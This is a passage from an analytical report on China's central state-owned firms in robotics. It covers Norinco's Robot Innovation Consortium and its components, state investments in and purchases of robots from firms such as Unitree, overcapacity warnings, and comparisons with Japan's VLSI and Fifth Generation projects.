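| Sinomach | Perception and control algorithms for a tomato-picking robot | Software |
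| State Grid | International standards for robots in the power industry | Standards |

Members must have developed all of these before the consortium existed, so the list shows what they brought to it. The list includes no test results, prices or customers.

The ten target uses are:

- inspecting sites in harsh conditions
- unstacking and moving bins in logistics centres
- picking and delivering parts in car assembly
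- harvesting crops
- tunnelling through difficult ground on high plateaus
- taking samples from steelmaking converters
- moving airport baggage
- working around fire and explosives
- inspecting and repairing live power lines
- assembling ship hulls

A humanoid robot might suit the tasks involving bins, car parts and baggage. Most of the other tasks need specialised machines, some of which could work with very little AI.

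Yicai Global's *Chinese Central SOEs Shift Focus to Industrial Robots From Acrobats* (2026) contrasts the state firms' stand with the backflips and dances of earlier years. It reports that CRRC's logistics and welding robots cut production cycles by about 40% and 99.5% of their welds passed inspection the first time. A 40% shorter cycle would let a line make two-thirds more in the same time, if nothing else slowed it down. Yicai Global counts 263 robots on the stand, but 刘园园 counts 263 exhibits, some of which were parts, such as a China Mobile circuit board that handles a robot's communications, positioning and identity checks.

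### The screw, the magnet and the joint

An electric motor spins fast with little force, but a robot's knee has to move slowly with a lot of force. Many joints use gears to trade speed for force. Some humanoids instead use a motor to turn a screw, which moves a rod in and out. The rod pulls on the limb from one side, much as a muscle does.

In an ordinary ball screw, steel balls roll in the groove between a screw and a nut, and the nut moves along the screw as the screw turns. A **planetary roller screw** replaces the balls with threaded rollers, arranged around the screw like planets around the sun. Each roller touches the screw and the nut at many points along its thread, whereas a ball touches each at only one or two. This spreads the load more widely, so a roller screw can carry more weight than a ball screw of the same size and survive harder knocks, such as a robot's foot hitting the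 ground.

The force that a screw produces is

force = 2π × efficiency × torque ÷ lead

where the lead is the distance the nut travels in one turn. Suppose a motor supplies 2 newton-metres of torque to a screw with a lead of 4 millimetres and an efficiency of 85%. The nut pushes with about 2,700 newtons, roughly the weight of 270 kilograms. If it pushes on a lever 5 centimetres from the centre of the knee, the knee gets about 130 newton-metres, enough for a fairly large humanoid. At 3,000 turns a minute the nut moves 20 centimetres a second.

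These screws are hard to make because the threads on all the rollers have to match to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. Otherwise, a few contacts carry most of the load and wear out early. A robot's knee that bends once a second for an eight-hour shift bends 8.6 million times in 300 days. China State Shipbuilding describes its screw as highly reliable, but a buyer would want to know how many such cycles it lasts.

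A motor turns because current in its coils pushes against the field of its magnet ring. The strongest common magnets are made of neodymium, iron and boron. With a stronger field, the motor needs less current for the same torque, and the heat in the coils falls with the square of the current. A field 10% stronger therefore cuts that heat by about 17%, which matters in a robot's leg because it has little room for cooling.

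Motor makers often glue separate curved magnets around a rotor. China Rare Earth Group makes a single ring magnet instead, which is easier to assemble and can give a more even field, so the motor turns more smoothly. The company presumably presses magnetic powder in a magnetic field to line up the grains, then heats it until it fuses. The product's name suggests two versions, one with grains that point straight out from the centre and another with grains angled to concentrate the field where the motor needs it. Both are harder to make than a flat magnet because the ring shrinks unevenly in the furnace and can crack.

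China Aerospace Science and Technology advertises its integrated linear joint as having high thrust density, meaning that it produces a lot of force for its size or weight. "Integrated" usually means that the motor, screw, sensors and control electronics share one housing, which reduces weight and cabling. Saving weight low on a leg is especially useful because the robot has to swing that weight at every step. The drawback is that the coils heat the electronics and magnets packed beside them, and neodymium magnets weaken as they get hotter.

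A joint of this kind could use the other two products. Combining the products would be an obvious first project for a consortium, but none of the three companies is reported to have done so.

### How it compares with the February consortium

| | February consortium | Robot Innovation Consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | None named | Norinco |
| Members | Central SOEs, private companies, universities and research institutes; no number given | The same types plus industry associations; more than 100 |
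| Field | Embodied AI | Robots of all kinds |
| Purpose | Five priorities, from datasets to finance | Joint research, shared uses and shared results |
| Published outputs | None | Ten achievements and ten target uses |

The two bodies' purposes overlap more than the table shows. According to 黄雨祺's article for China Mobile, the August body is meant to pool computing, networks, data and scenarios to bring robots into large-scale use sooner. CGTN (2026) also lists scenarios, datasets and core technologies among the February consortium's priorities. The clearest difference is finance, which only the February consortium has taken on.

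No public source explains how the two relate. They may share members, and SASAC may intend the Norinco group to do the engineering while the February consortium finds sites and money. That division of work would fit the usual difference between an innovation consortium and an industry community.

### Norinco's military robots

Two entries on the consortium's lists could have military uses. One is Norinco's own achievement, which is for 特种作业, a term that normally refers to hazardous or specialised work, not special forces. The other is a target use involving fire and explosives. This could mean a chemical plant, a munitions factory or bomb disposal, but the published lists do not specify which.

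Norinco makes military robots. It first showed a humanoid "robot soldier" in public at the Zhuhai air show on 7 December 2026, according to *机器兵可同步复刻人体动作 人形机器兵首亮相* (央广网, 2026). The robot is about the size of an adult soldier and can wear existing helmets and kit. It has versions for combat engineers, scouts and chemical-defence troops. It can squat to observe, crawl on its side, place explosive tubes to clear obstacles, and work alongside four-legged "robot wolves".

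The robot copies the movements of an operator in a motion-capture suit. As described, it is a remote-controlled machine for dangerous places, and the report does not say that it chooses targets or fires a weapon. Norinco showed the robot in a display of 468 items of equipment for export, 144 of them new or improved, and the report does not mention any orders for it.

The report does not mention the consortium either, and there is no public evidence that any member's work has gone into the robot soldier. Such work would be easy to transfer, because a good knee joint works equally well in a warehouse robot and a military one. MERICS notes that many Chinese robot firms try to distance themselves from military work, but expects China's policy of "military-civil fusion" to make defence and police ties harder to avoid. A private company or university joining a group led by an arms maker would want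 written limits on how Norinco may use its designs. The consortium has not published any such limits.

### SASAC's 32 innovation consortia

Innovation consortia are an older and better-defined type of body than industry communities. SASAC has created 32 of them in four batches since 2019, with 27 lead firms, a few of which lead more than one. They work in information technology, energy, materials, manufacturing, green technology and space, among other fields. 刘园园 reported in December that together they involve more than 1,200 organisations and have taken on more than 1,600 tasks. That averages about 38 organisations and 50 tasks per consortium, although some organisations probably belong to several. With over 100 members, the Robot Innovation Consortium is unusually large.

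The Robot Innovation Consortium is probably one of the 32 consortia, but SASAC has not confirmed this. On 2 December 2026 SASAC announced a fourth batch of nine, in robotics, quantum technology, low-altitude aviation and other fields. The reports name neither the nine consortia nor their leaders. SASAC's director, Cheng Fubo, had already given the total as 32 in October, according to China Daily's *SOEs to strengthen scientific innovation* (2026). If the nine were new in December, the October total should have been 23. More likely, they already existed and the December event was a formal launch, which would fit a robotics consortium formed in August.

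At the same event in December, SASAC started an upgrade of all the consortia, with 2030 as the target date. *国务院国资委启动“十五五”中央企业创新联合体升级行动* (戴小河, 2026) divides the upgrade into three parts: what the consortia do, how members cooperate and how SASAC manages them. Under the first, SASAC wants more work on "root technologies", the basic technologies other products depend on, and on technologies that a whole industry can use.

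The second part is the most practical. 每日经济新闻 (2026), relaying a SASAC statement, reports that the consortia are to set up platforms for matching suppliers with customers and for testing prototypes, get new products into use faster, and share costs, profits and risks. For the roller screw, this could mean State Grid tries an early batch in its inspection robots and the consortium covers part of the loss if the screws fail. At present, a robot maker that tries an unproven screw bears that loss alone, so it has good reason to keep buying foreign ones.

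Under the third part, the lead firm is responsible for the whole consortium and SASAC will assess results more strictly. SASAC can therefore hold Norinco's executives to account for the robotics work. But if SASAC judges a lead firm by whether it finishes its tasks, the firm may prefer easy ones.

Each consortium must now write a plan through 2030. In 2027 SASAC will try out AI-driven research methods, faster approval for urgent tasks and research money reserved for young scientists. The announcements refer to an overall goal for 2030 but do not state it, so outsiders cannot yet measure the upgrade against it.

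The consortia also draw on the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which runs many of China's leading research institutes. On 8 October 2026 SASAC and the academy signed four cooperation agreements and 14 contracts for major projects, a record number, in fields that include robotics. China Daily reports that 28 of the academy's institutes now take part in 14 of the innovation consortia. The other 18 consortia have none. It is unclear whether Norinco's consortium is one of those 18, or how many of the 14 contracts concern robots.

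Central SOEs and the academy have carried out more than 1,200 joint projects since June 2023, worth over 32 billion yuan, or about 27 million each on average. The academy's president, Hou Jianguo, wants companies to join research earlier and institutes to stay involved after a product goes into use. This makes sense for precision parts, because scientists who developed the steel for a screw could see how it wore out in a real robot and adjust the steel before the factory ordered thousands more. Three years into the partnership, SASAC and the academy are still working on rules for intellectual property and shared risk.

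### Nvidia's computers and imported screws

Whether any of this reduces China's dependence on foreign technology depends on which technologies China gets from abroad. MERICS finds that China relies on other countries mainly for software and computing, and to a lesser extent for high-end mechanical parts.

Robot makers use Nvidia's products both to develop robots and to run them. Galbot built a dataset of robot hand grasps in Isaac Sim, Nvidia's simulator. Unitree trains its robots in Isaac Lab, a program in which simulated robots learn by trial and error, often thousands at once. UBTech, Galbot, Unitree, EngineAI and AgiBot were among the first companies to receive the Jetson Thor, Nvidia's latest onboard computer for robots. A company that stopped using Nvidia's products would therefore have to replace its development tools as well as the onboard computer.

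US export controls have mostly not covered these onboard computers. According to MERICS, they calculate fast but move data in and out of memory relatively slowly, and they cannot be linked together, so they are of little use for training large models in a data centre. MERICS warns that the controls may tighten as the chips improve. That is a guess about American policy, but the named companies are good evidence that a ban would hurt. New robot models would suffer most, since robots already in use would keep their computers.

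The evidence on hardware is more mixed. China's electric car industry already makes batteries, cameras, motors and laser sensors that robot makers can adapt, and China is strong in rare-earth magnets and many kinds of actuator, the devices that move a robot's joints. MERICS, citing a February 2025 Morgan Stanley study, reports that China has 63% of the key companies in the humanoid supply chain. This is a share of companies, so a small bracket maker could count as much as the only supplier of a critical bearing. MERICS also reports that Chinese makers took over 57% of the domestic market for industrial robots in 2024, overtaking foreign makers for the first time. That supports its finding of rapid localisation, but only for factory robots, not for the parts inside humanoids.

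The main exception is screws. Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning. MERICS takes this figure from an August 2025 article by a Chinese fund company, which has some reason to stress how much of a promising market is left to win. But the figure is broadly consistent with a separate Chinese ranking that MERICS cites, which gives Japan an A for key components such as motors, gears, screws and sensors, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C. The United States gets the A in computing and data processing.

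Price is part of the same problem. An average Chinese humanoid costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. A Chinese broker estimates that one would pay for itself at 160,000 yuan, or two years of a worker's wages, assuming it does as much as the worker. UBTech's founder says humanoids in factories are only half as efficient as people, which would lower the break-even price to 80,000 yuan unless the robot worked a second shift. A Chinese article cited in MERICS's notes prices the Jetson Thor at 25,000 yuan, nearly a third of that lower break-even price. A cheaper computer would therefore help bring down the robot's price, as would cheaper screws.

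### Which gaps the consortium's work addresses

The roller screw is the closest match to a weakness that MERICS identifies. It can do a similar job in a robot's joint to the ball screws in the 90% figure, though it is a different product, and a Chinese supplier would give robot makers an alternative to imports. The integrated joint may also help if it contains a Chinese screw, but its maker has not said what is inside.

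The magnet rings strengthen an area where China already leads. They may still help, because smoother motors make fine movements easier and MERICS lists precision among Chinese robots' weaknesses. The aluminium parts reduce weight, which MERICS does not list as a problem.

Nothing on the list of achievements replaces Nvidia's simulator, training software or onboard computer. The only software listed is for picking tomatoes, a difficult task, and even if it works, it would not give other robot makers a general tool. Norinco's product range may include its own software or chips, but the list gives no details.

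Wu Gangliang, a researcher at the China Enterprise Reform and Development Society, similarly told Yicai Global that the state firms are strong in providing places to use the technology and in assembling systems, but still lag in core algorithms and in making hardware and software work together. Wu thinks they should offer their sites to the rest of the industry and not try to control the whole supply chain, and that SASAC should include data sharing in their performance evaluations. Wu's advice about the supply chain seems right for software at least, since the Chinese companies that MERICS names as leaders in robot models, such as AgiBot and Galbot, are private. Shipbuilders and rare-earth producers are better suited to making screws and magnets because they already have the metallurgists and furnaces.

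Others are working on the onboard computer. The Beijing government reports that new products at the August conference included "brain-cerebellum fusion chips", evidently meant to handle both a robot's planning and its movement. It does not credit them to the consortium. Developers could move some of the training now done on Nvidia's chips to SASAC's free pool of domestic computing cards. But the cards are in data centres, so they cannot replace the computer inside a robot. A developer who relies on Isaac would also first need a simulator that runs on them. Norinco's consortium has more than 100 members who could share the cost of writing such a simulator, but it has not announced a plan to do so.

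## State firms as buyers of robots and investors in them

The February consortium's fifth priority is to link industry and finance, but no public report describes a deal made in the consortium's name. Central SOEs have nevertheless used their own money to buy shares in robot makers, set up companies with them and order robots. The energy companies have been the most active, and much of what they did in 2026 involved Unitree, which makes four-legged and humanoid robots in Hangzhou.

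### Shares in Unitree

Unitree listed on Shanghai's STAR Market in August 2026. It offered 10% of its enlarged share capital at 150.80 yuan a share, to raise about 6.1 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). It reserved a fifth of the offering for strategic investors, who pay the offer price and agree not to sell for a set period. Three of these investors belong to central SOEs: China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC), China Southern Power Grid and China Telecom. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek、腾讯等获宇树科技战略配售* lists them alongside the AI company DeepSeek and an arm of Tencent.

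The CNPC and Southern Grid arms each received Unitree shares worth about 136 million yuan and must hold them for 12 months, according to 陆如翊 (2026), in *中石油和南方电网参与战略配售！能源电力资本为何参投宇树科技*. CNPC's 903,290 shares are about 0.22% of the company, which gives CNPC no real say because Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, and related parties hold 65% of the votes.

Unitree did not need the state firms' money. Institutions bid for more than 2,700 times the shares first set aside for them, and the two energy firms' investments made up only 4.5% of the money raised. The investments look more like a way to start a working relationship, since CNPC's investment arm, Kunlun Capital, signed a cooperation memorandum with Unitree at about the same time.

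Unitree's shares closed at 687 yuan on 20 August, their second day of trading, according to the China Securities Journal. At that price, CNPC's stake was worth about 620 million yuan, a paper gain of more than 480 million.

### CNPC's joint venture

In November CNPC planned a company with Unitree and Beijing Fanjie Intelligent Technology, a start-up that develops AI models for robots. Yicai Global's *China's Energy Industry Is Becoming Testing Ground for Embodied AI* describes the CNPC partner as an investment platform, but the antitrust filing names Kunlun Manufacturing, which makes energy equipment, with Kunlun Capital acting alongside it. This matters because an equipment maker can build and service robots, while an investment arm mostly holds shares.

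The two CNPC companies own 60% of the venture, and Unitree and Fanjie own 20% each. 每日经济新闻 reports that Kunlun Manufacturing, Unitree and Fanjie will control it jointly. In antitrust law, joint control usually means the smaller partners can block some major decisions, such as the budget or the choice of senior managers.

The venture has moved quickly. Beijing's market regulator invited comments on the plan from 4 to 13 November. By 3 December the partners had registered the company in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing, with capital of 48 million yuan, according to a later 每日经济新闻 report. *Verkörperte KI erweitert den Einsatz in realer Welt* (陈茜, 2026) reports that the national market regulator has cleared the venture without conditions. There are no reports of any orders or of robots in use.

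Registered capital is the amount that owners promise to pay in, and Chinese law gives them up to five years to do so. If the partners pay in proportion to their shares, CNPC owes 28.8 million yuan and the others owe 9.6 million each. The total of 48 million yuan would pay 60 engineers 400,000 yuan a year for two years, leaving nothing to spend on robots. That total is about a tenth of CNPC's paper gain on its Unitree shares.

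The robots are to inspect oilfields, refineries, pipelines and storage tanks, and to go in first after a leak or fire. Global Times' *Unitree ties up with oil giant, AI startup to develop embodied AI* (2026) also mentions filling stations, battery-swapping stations and overseas markets. Unitree's listing documents set out a plausible exchange in which CNPC would provide sites, emergency drills, explosion-protection rules and the criteria its engineers use to identify faulty machines. Unitree would provide four-legged robots with gas detectors, thermal cameras and microphones.

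Unitree already sells an explosion-proof robot dog, the B2-Ex, which it says can carry 70 kilograms and climb a 45-degree slope. Global Times also mentions the robot's IP66 rating, but that covers only dust and jets of water. A refinery would need separate certification that the robot cannot ignite gas.

CNPC has other robots, including an explosion-proof inspection robot that its subsidiary Kunlun Digital helped develop and that works in Xinjiang's oilfields at 40 degrees below zero. 陆如翊 reports that one of these robots replaced more than 350 inspection visits by workers over the Spring Festival holiday. The new venture will therefore have to offer something that CNPC cannot already get from its own subsidiary. Sinopec, the other big oil producer, has a robot that travels along a cable above a field of liquefied gas tanks at its Zhenhai refinery. It makes 12 rounds a day and can detect a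 leak 50 metres away, according to 第一财经's *从战略配售到实体合营，能源工业场景成具身智能商业化“试金石”* (2026). A robot on a cable cannot fall over or get lost, so it may well work better than a walking robot at a fixed site.

Pan Helin, a member of an MIIT expert committee, expects CNPC to collect data from Unitree's robots and return it to Unitree for improvements. But Pan told 陈茜 that it is not yet clear whether Unitree can make CNPC's production more efficient. A sale to Sinopec would be better evidence of that than an order from CNPC, because CNPC owns most of the venture.

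### China Southern Power Grid

Southern Grid, which runs the power network in five southern provinces and regions, signed a framework agreement with Unitree on 22 September. 证券时报 reports that they agreed to develop technology and write standards together and to look for business abroad. The notice gives no sums or quantities. Such framework agreements usually commit neither side to buy anything.

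The agreement may still change how grid companies buy robots. They used to issue a specification, and a supplier adapted its product until it passed the acceptance test. In 林春挺's *电网引入具身智能，机器人上岗解放高危人力还有多远* (2026), Wang Yongli of North China Electric Power University argues that Southern Grid is now helping to define the product.

Southern Grid has its own robot dog, Feiyun (吠云), and produced three versions of it in three years. According to 陆如翊, one dog at a 220-kilovolt substation in Dongguan does the work of nine older inspection devices and has cut workers' inspection rounds by more than 80%. Another began operating at a substation of Macau's power company in December 2025. Southern Grid is also testing a humanoid robot at a 500-kilovolt substation.

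The robots are less reliable at judging what they see. In Guangzhou's Huangpu district, Southern Grid's humanoid and four-legged robots identify faults correctly more than 90% of the time. If that figure is the share of real faults they catch, they could miss almost one in ten. Liang Shouyu, who heads the company's AI research centre, wants no errors in inspections, photographs or reports.

Liang names three obstacles in 林春挺's *机器人投入电力现场：三道关卡待跨越* (2026). Robots must never lose control near high-voltage equipment. They must complete a long job without help, from finding the right cabinet to closing it again. They must also handle tools precisely enough to touch a small test point with a voltage probe.

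Southern Grid tested these abilities in a contest that drew 93 teams. Fifteen reached the practical round, where robots had to inspect a substation, cut the power in an emergency and check for voltage before a worker replaced a meter. Many teams failed at the cabinet doors. Liang blames the robots' poor planning over long sequences of steps and notes that in many public demonstrations, robots follow movements engineers programmed in advance.

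A person could take over by remote control when a robot gets stuck, but Liang does not think this would work with thousands of robots in remote substations. Industry insiders told 林春挺 that the power industry is still running small trials and that large-scale use is some years away.

### State Grid's reported 6.8 billion yuan

The largest reported purchase is also the least certain. Several Chinese outlets write that State Grid issued an internal plan in April 2026 to buy 8,500 robots that year for 6.8 billion yuan. State Grid does not appear to have confirmed it. 陆如翊 gives this breakdown, from which the average prices follow:

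| Type | Number | Budget (yuan) | Average price (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged inspection robots | 5,000 | 1.5 billion | 300,000 |
| Two-armed inspection robots | 3,000 | 1.8 billion | 600,000 |
| Humanoids for live power lines | 500 | 2.5 billion | 5 million |

These budgets add up to 5.8 billion yuan, a billion short of the reported total. The rest could be for software, training and maintenance, or one of the numbers could be wrong.

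At a wage of 80,000 yuan a year, which is implied by a broker's estimate that MERICS cites, a robot dog would have to replace one worker for almost four years to pay for itself. A humanoid built to work on live power lines would take more than 60 years. Live-line workers earn more than 80,000 yuan and their job is dangerous, so State Grid might accept a poor return. But it would be paying ten times the price of an ordinary Chinese humanoid for work that Southern Grid's experts say robots cannot yet do reliably.

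The plan, worth four times Unitree's 2025 revenue, would transform the market if State Grid carried it out. Worldwide sales of four-legged robots for industrial manufacturing were about $77 million in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by 第一财经. The robot dogs in State Grid's plan would cost about $220 million. IDC may count power companies separately, but the gap suggests that State Grid had not bought most of the dogs by the end of June.

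中财网's *具身智能从造出来到卖出去 优必选订单破10亿获国网68亿集采* (2026) reports that UBTech won the whole of State Grid's 6.8 billion yuan order. This is hard to believe, because the same article, which summarises an unnamed broker's note, puts UBTech's new orders in the first half at just over 1 billion yuan. UBTech also announced its move into the power industry only on 8 July, when it agreed with Shenhao, a Hangzhou technology company, to develop humanoids for substations. 每日经济新闻 lists the intended tasks, including taking temperatures, operating switchgear and attaching earthing wires, but mentions no order from State Grid.

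### China Mobile as buyer, developer and seller

In July 2025, a Hangzhou subsidiary of China Mobile awarded an order of about 124 million yuan for humanoid robots and related equipment, then one of China's largest orders for humanoids. AgiBot won the part for full-size robots, with a budget of 78 million yuan. Unitree won the other part, worth 46.05 million, for smaller humanoids, computing backpacks and robot hands.

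These sums were ceilings, and there is no reliable figure for the number of robots, so the price per robot can't be calculated. At MERICS's figure of 300,000 to 500,000 yuan for an average Chinese humanoid, AgiBot's part would buy roughly 160 to 260 robots. Unitree's part also includes hands and computers, so even a rough estimate is difficult.

China Mobile described the purchase as contract manufacturing, in which one company makes products for another to sell, so many of the robots were probably meant for its customers. The Hangzhou subsidiary has a line of connected robots and offers packages for seven uses: training grounds, inspection, commercial shows, greeting visitors, elderly care, factories and catering. In June 2026 it brought in more than a hundred sales staff from 34 provincial and specialist companies to see them, according to China Mobile's *中国移动举办具身智能专题研讨会，聚焦政企市场加速方案落地* (2026).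 A start-up would struggle to build a sales network of that size.

China Mobile also uses the robots itself. Its article *中国移动亮相太阳岛年会* (2026) reports that they guide customers and promote products in more than 50 of its shops, and that several work together in an unstaffed canteen on its Hangzhou campus. In the same article, the company complains that the industry has many samples and few products. The uses it has published are mostly light service work, where mistakes do little harm. It has not published sales figures or said how many customers ordered again.

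### The funds behind the purchases

One of China Mobile's funds also co-led an investment in Unitree in June 2025, a month before Unitree won its part of the order. That makes the order weaker evidence of independent demand. It does not show favouritism, since Unitree was already a leading robot maker and AgiBot won the larger part.

In November 2026, China Mobile offered to support small specialised companies from an industry fund of around 10 billion yuan, and offered about 1 billion yuan for joint research. 新华网's *6G共创 智赢未来 中国移动正式发布6G智能应用共创行动* (2026) reports that the money is for uses of 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. Connected robots are one of the ten fields covered, so robot makers can expect only part of the money.

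SASAC entrusted a larger fund for emerging industries in general to China Reform Holdings, a central SOE that invests state capital. China Reform launched the fund in December 2025 with a first phase of 51 billion yuan. Its fields include AI and advanced equipment, but it is unclear how much of the money, if any, has reached robot makers. The fund is more than eight times as large as Unitree's share offering, so even a small allocation could finance several young companies.

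Unitree could have raised its money without any of these funds. State investment would most help companies that have a working robot and an interested customer but no cash to build their first hundred machines. The known stakes provide little evidence of whether central SOEs are willing to take the risk of funding such companies.

### Who buys the robots

Leading robot makers do not publish the share of their sales that goes to state buyers. According to Unitree's prospectus, overseas customers provided 43.65% of the company's main business revenue in 2025, so state buyers in China provided at most about 56%. Their actual share must be lower, because some of Unitree's Chinese customers are private.

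中财网 reports that more than 60% of worldwide humanoid robot shipments still go to entertainment, research and education, but it does not separate exhibitions from other entertainment. These categories overlap with state buyers, because most Chinese universities and many museums are public. When a public university buys a humanoid for its laboratory, it spends state money, but the purchase is not evidence of factory demand.

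According to *超2亿机器人大单，银河通用拿下* (许, 2026), early state buyers of robots were mainly universities, research institutes and robot innovation centres, which bought between a few and several dozen. Local training centres, data-collection centres and large state firms have since become important customers.

许 describes a tender by an energy company in Yibin, Sichuan, for 500 units: 380 wheeled robots, 80 heavy-duty robots, 10 robot dogs and 30 robot-run shops. In June 2026 the company ranked Galbot's bid first, at 235.9 million yuan, or about 470,000 yuan per unit with related equipment. It was the largest first-ranked bid in a public tender for embodied robots so far that year.

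The buyer of the 380 wheeled robots is a local state company, not a central SOE. It was founded in July 2025, and its main business is charging stations, solar power and energy storage. It is unclear why it needs the robots. They may be for lease, data collection or other companies' sites, and some of those uses could be sensible. But an order is easier to judge when the buyer will use the robots in its own operations, as when a grid operator uses them to replace inspection rounds.

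### The overcapacity warning and the market since

On 27 November 2025, Li Chao, a spokeswoman for the National Development and Reform Commission, warned that very similar humanoid robots could flood the market and squeeze out research. Li said that China had more than 150 humanoid makers, over half of them start-ups or companies from other industries. In August 2026, the commission told local governments to suit robotics to local conditions and avoid blindly following others, according to 网易's *国家发改委：发展机器人产业必须因地制宜 防止盲目跟风、一哄而上* (2026). It evidently thought the rush into the industry was not over. There does not seem to be a newer official count showing whether the number of makers has fallen.

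Sales have grown fast since the first warning. The China Securities Journal cites a Morgan Stanley figure of about 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up 272% on a year earlier. Chinese companies shipped 97% of them. 中财网 puts Chinese output of embodied AI machines at more than 40,000 over the same six months. The two figures probably cover different kinds of robot, so the difference does not measure unsold stock.

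Prices have also fallen. According to IDC, the number of industrial four-legged robots in use grew by 538% and the value of the market by 194%, which implies that the average price fell by more than half. Ye Yangsheng, a co-founder of the robotics company SEER, told the China Securities Journal that the cost of many parts had halved as production grew. Cheaper parts benefit customers and any robot maker whose prices fall more slowly than its costs.

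The price of renting a humanoid robot for a day has fallen from 30,000 yuan to the low thousands, and nine in ten rental stalls at Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics market, have gone, 中财网 reports. People mostly rent humanoids for events, so the decline is better evidence about demand for robots as entertainment than about demand for robots as workers.

Unitree's growth has slowed as well. Its revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, but it expected growth of only 36% to 45% in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's Unitree launches IPO process amid humanoid robotics boom* (2026). The market for humanoids grew far faster, so Unitree was probably losing market share, cutting prices or both. Investors still valued the company at about 1,000 times its 2025 net profit, based on its share price on 20 August. Two other robot makers, Leju and Deep Robotics, have applied to list.

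Most robot makers are further from a profit than Unitree. UBS does not expect the industry in general to become profitable in 2026, and it forecasts wider industrial use between 2027 and 2029. Many makers therefore need several more years of money from investors or from customers who will accept an unfinished product.

### Whether state demand helps the right companies

Those who favour state purchases argue that a patient customer with hard problems can support a young company through these years. Southern Grid's robot dog is the best evidence. It improved over three versions, replaced equipment the company already used and gained a second customer in Macau. But Southern Grid developed it in-house, so it shows that a demanding site can improve a robot, not that state orders can turn a start-up into a reliable supplier. The contest also offers some evidence that demanding tasks help improve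 robots, because teams that failed at the cabinet doors learned exactly what to fix.

The opposing worry is that state orders keep weak companies alive. The angel investor Guo Tao told 第一财经 that teams that can make prototypes but can't win continuing factory orders will gradually leave the market. A local government could delay their exit by buying robots for a training centre, especially if the maker has promised to open a factory nearby. The commission's two warnings suggest officials take the risk seriously.

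However, there is little direct evidence that weak companies are surviving on state orders. Most of the known money from central SOEs has gone to strong companies. Unitree is profitable, and Galbot, which came first in Yibin, also has an order for more than 1,000 robots from Baida Precision, a manufacturer. If anything, central SOEs may be too cautious, leaving promising smaller makers to depend on local governments.

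State firms have the strongest case for buying inspection robots. Refineries and substations need daily inspection regardless of robotics policy, and their owners can count the rounds that workers no longer make. The case for buying general-purpose humanoids is much weaker. Wang Xingxing said in August that Unitree had not yet rolled out its own factory and meeting-room applications widely because the robots were too slow and handled unfamiliar situations poorly. A state firm that buys many such robots now would mostly be paying for research, and would do better to buy a few and pay the maker to improve them.

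## What earlier state-backed research consortia achieved

The February consortium has published too little to judge by its results, but Japan and the United States ran comparable consortia decades ago. Japan's VLSI project and the American consortium SEMATECH worked on chip manufacturing, and Japan's Fifth Generation project tried to build computers for AI. Economists have since measured some of the effects of such consortia on their members.

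### Japan's VLSI project

In 1976 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) brought together Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. The companies wanted to make very large-scale integrated (VLSI) chips, which pack far more circuits onto a piece of silicon, in time to match IBM's next computers. MITI's successor, METI, puts the cost of the four-year project at about 73 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion. *VLSI Revisited* (Sigurdson, 2004) reports that MITI paid 30 billion and the companies together paid the same, for a total of 60 billion. By either account, the companies paid at least half.

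The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation* describes how the five companies and a government laboratory sent researchers to a joint laboratory. The researchers worked on problems all five companies shared, such as printing finer lines and growing better silicon crystals, while the companies competed on products. The joint laboratory stood on NEC's premises, so the organisers gave it a separate entrance and dining room to keep NEC from gaining an advantage.

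By METI's figures, Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988. Products that used the project's results brought in more than 2.2 trillion yen in sales over the five years from 1983, 30 times the project's cost. Profits were only part of that, and the companies would have sold some of those chips anyway. Other factors also helped raise Japan's market share. Sigurdson mentions good quality control, which meant fewer faulty chips, and large parent companies that could pay for chip factories with money from their other businesses.

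Sigurdson reports that some company insiders think the project failed. They say its researchers had little support from their companies' business departments, and it concentrated on memory chips while neglecting microprocessors and software. It also chose the wrong technique. The planners expected chip makers in the 1980s to need electron beams to draw circuits, but engineers kept improving the older method of printing them with light. The mistake probably did little harm because customers wanted denser chips however the companies made them.

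The same insiders argue that the only real winners were Japan's equipment makers. Nikon and Canon were not members and received none of the shared results, but the project paid them for equipment and services. Nikon introduced its own machine for printing circuits in 1980, and Canon followed in 1983. One American company had previously held about 90% of that market. This is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that a supplier can gain more from a paying customer with hard problems than from joining the consortium.

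### The Fifth Generation project

MITI's next large computer project was more ambitious. In 1982 the ministry and private companies set up an institute called ICOT to build computers that could reason. The US National Academies list national laboratories, telecom companies and Fujitsu among the organisations that sent researchers. Koichi Furukawa of Keio University put the budget at about 54 billion yen over 11 years, all of it from MITI, according to *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993).

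ICOT based its work on logic programming. A programmer might state that any valve with a worn seal leaks and that valve 12 has a worn seal, and the computer would work out that valve 12 leaks. Each step of this kind is a logical inference. ICOT aimed to build a prototype with about 1,000 processors that could make 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second. The researchers first designed a suitable programming language, then divided the work into building specialized hardware for the language and writing software in it.

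ICOT came fairly close to its speed target. Furukawa forecast that by 2000 a single circuit board would make 20 million inferences a second, 100 times as many as ICOT's own machines. That implies about 200,000 a second for each of ICOT's single-processor boards. A thousand of these boards would make 200 million a second, within the target range, if they did not slow one another down.

Japan's Fifth Generation project missed many of its goals and did not produce technology that the country's computer industry wanted, according to a June 1992 New York Times story reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. But most of it ran properly only on ICOT's special machines, and MITI had to run a two-year follow-up project to adapt it to ordinary computers.

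Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the project was basic research that the government paid for on behalf of the whole world, and was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive. ICOT invited foreign researchers and held open symposiums from early on, which supports this view. Odagiri (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, finds that the project spread knowledge and brought researchers together in a country where they seldom changed employers, but doubts that it is a model for later projects.

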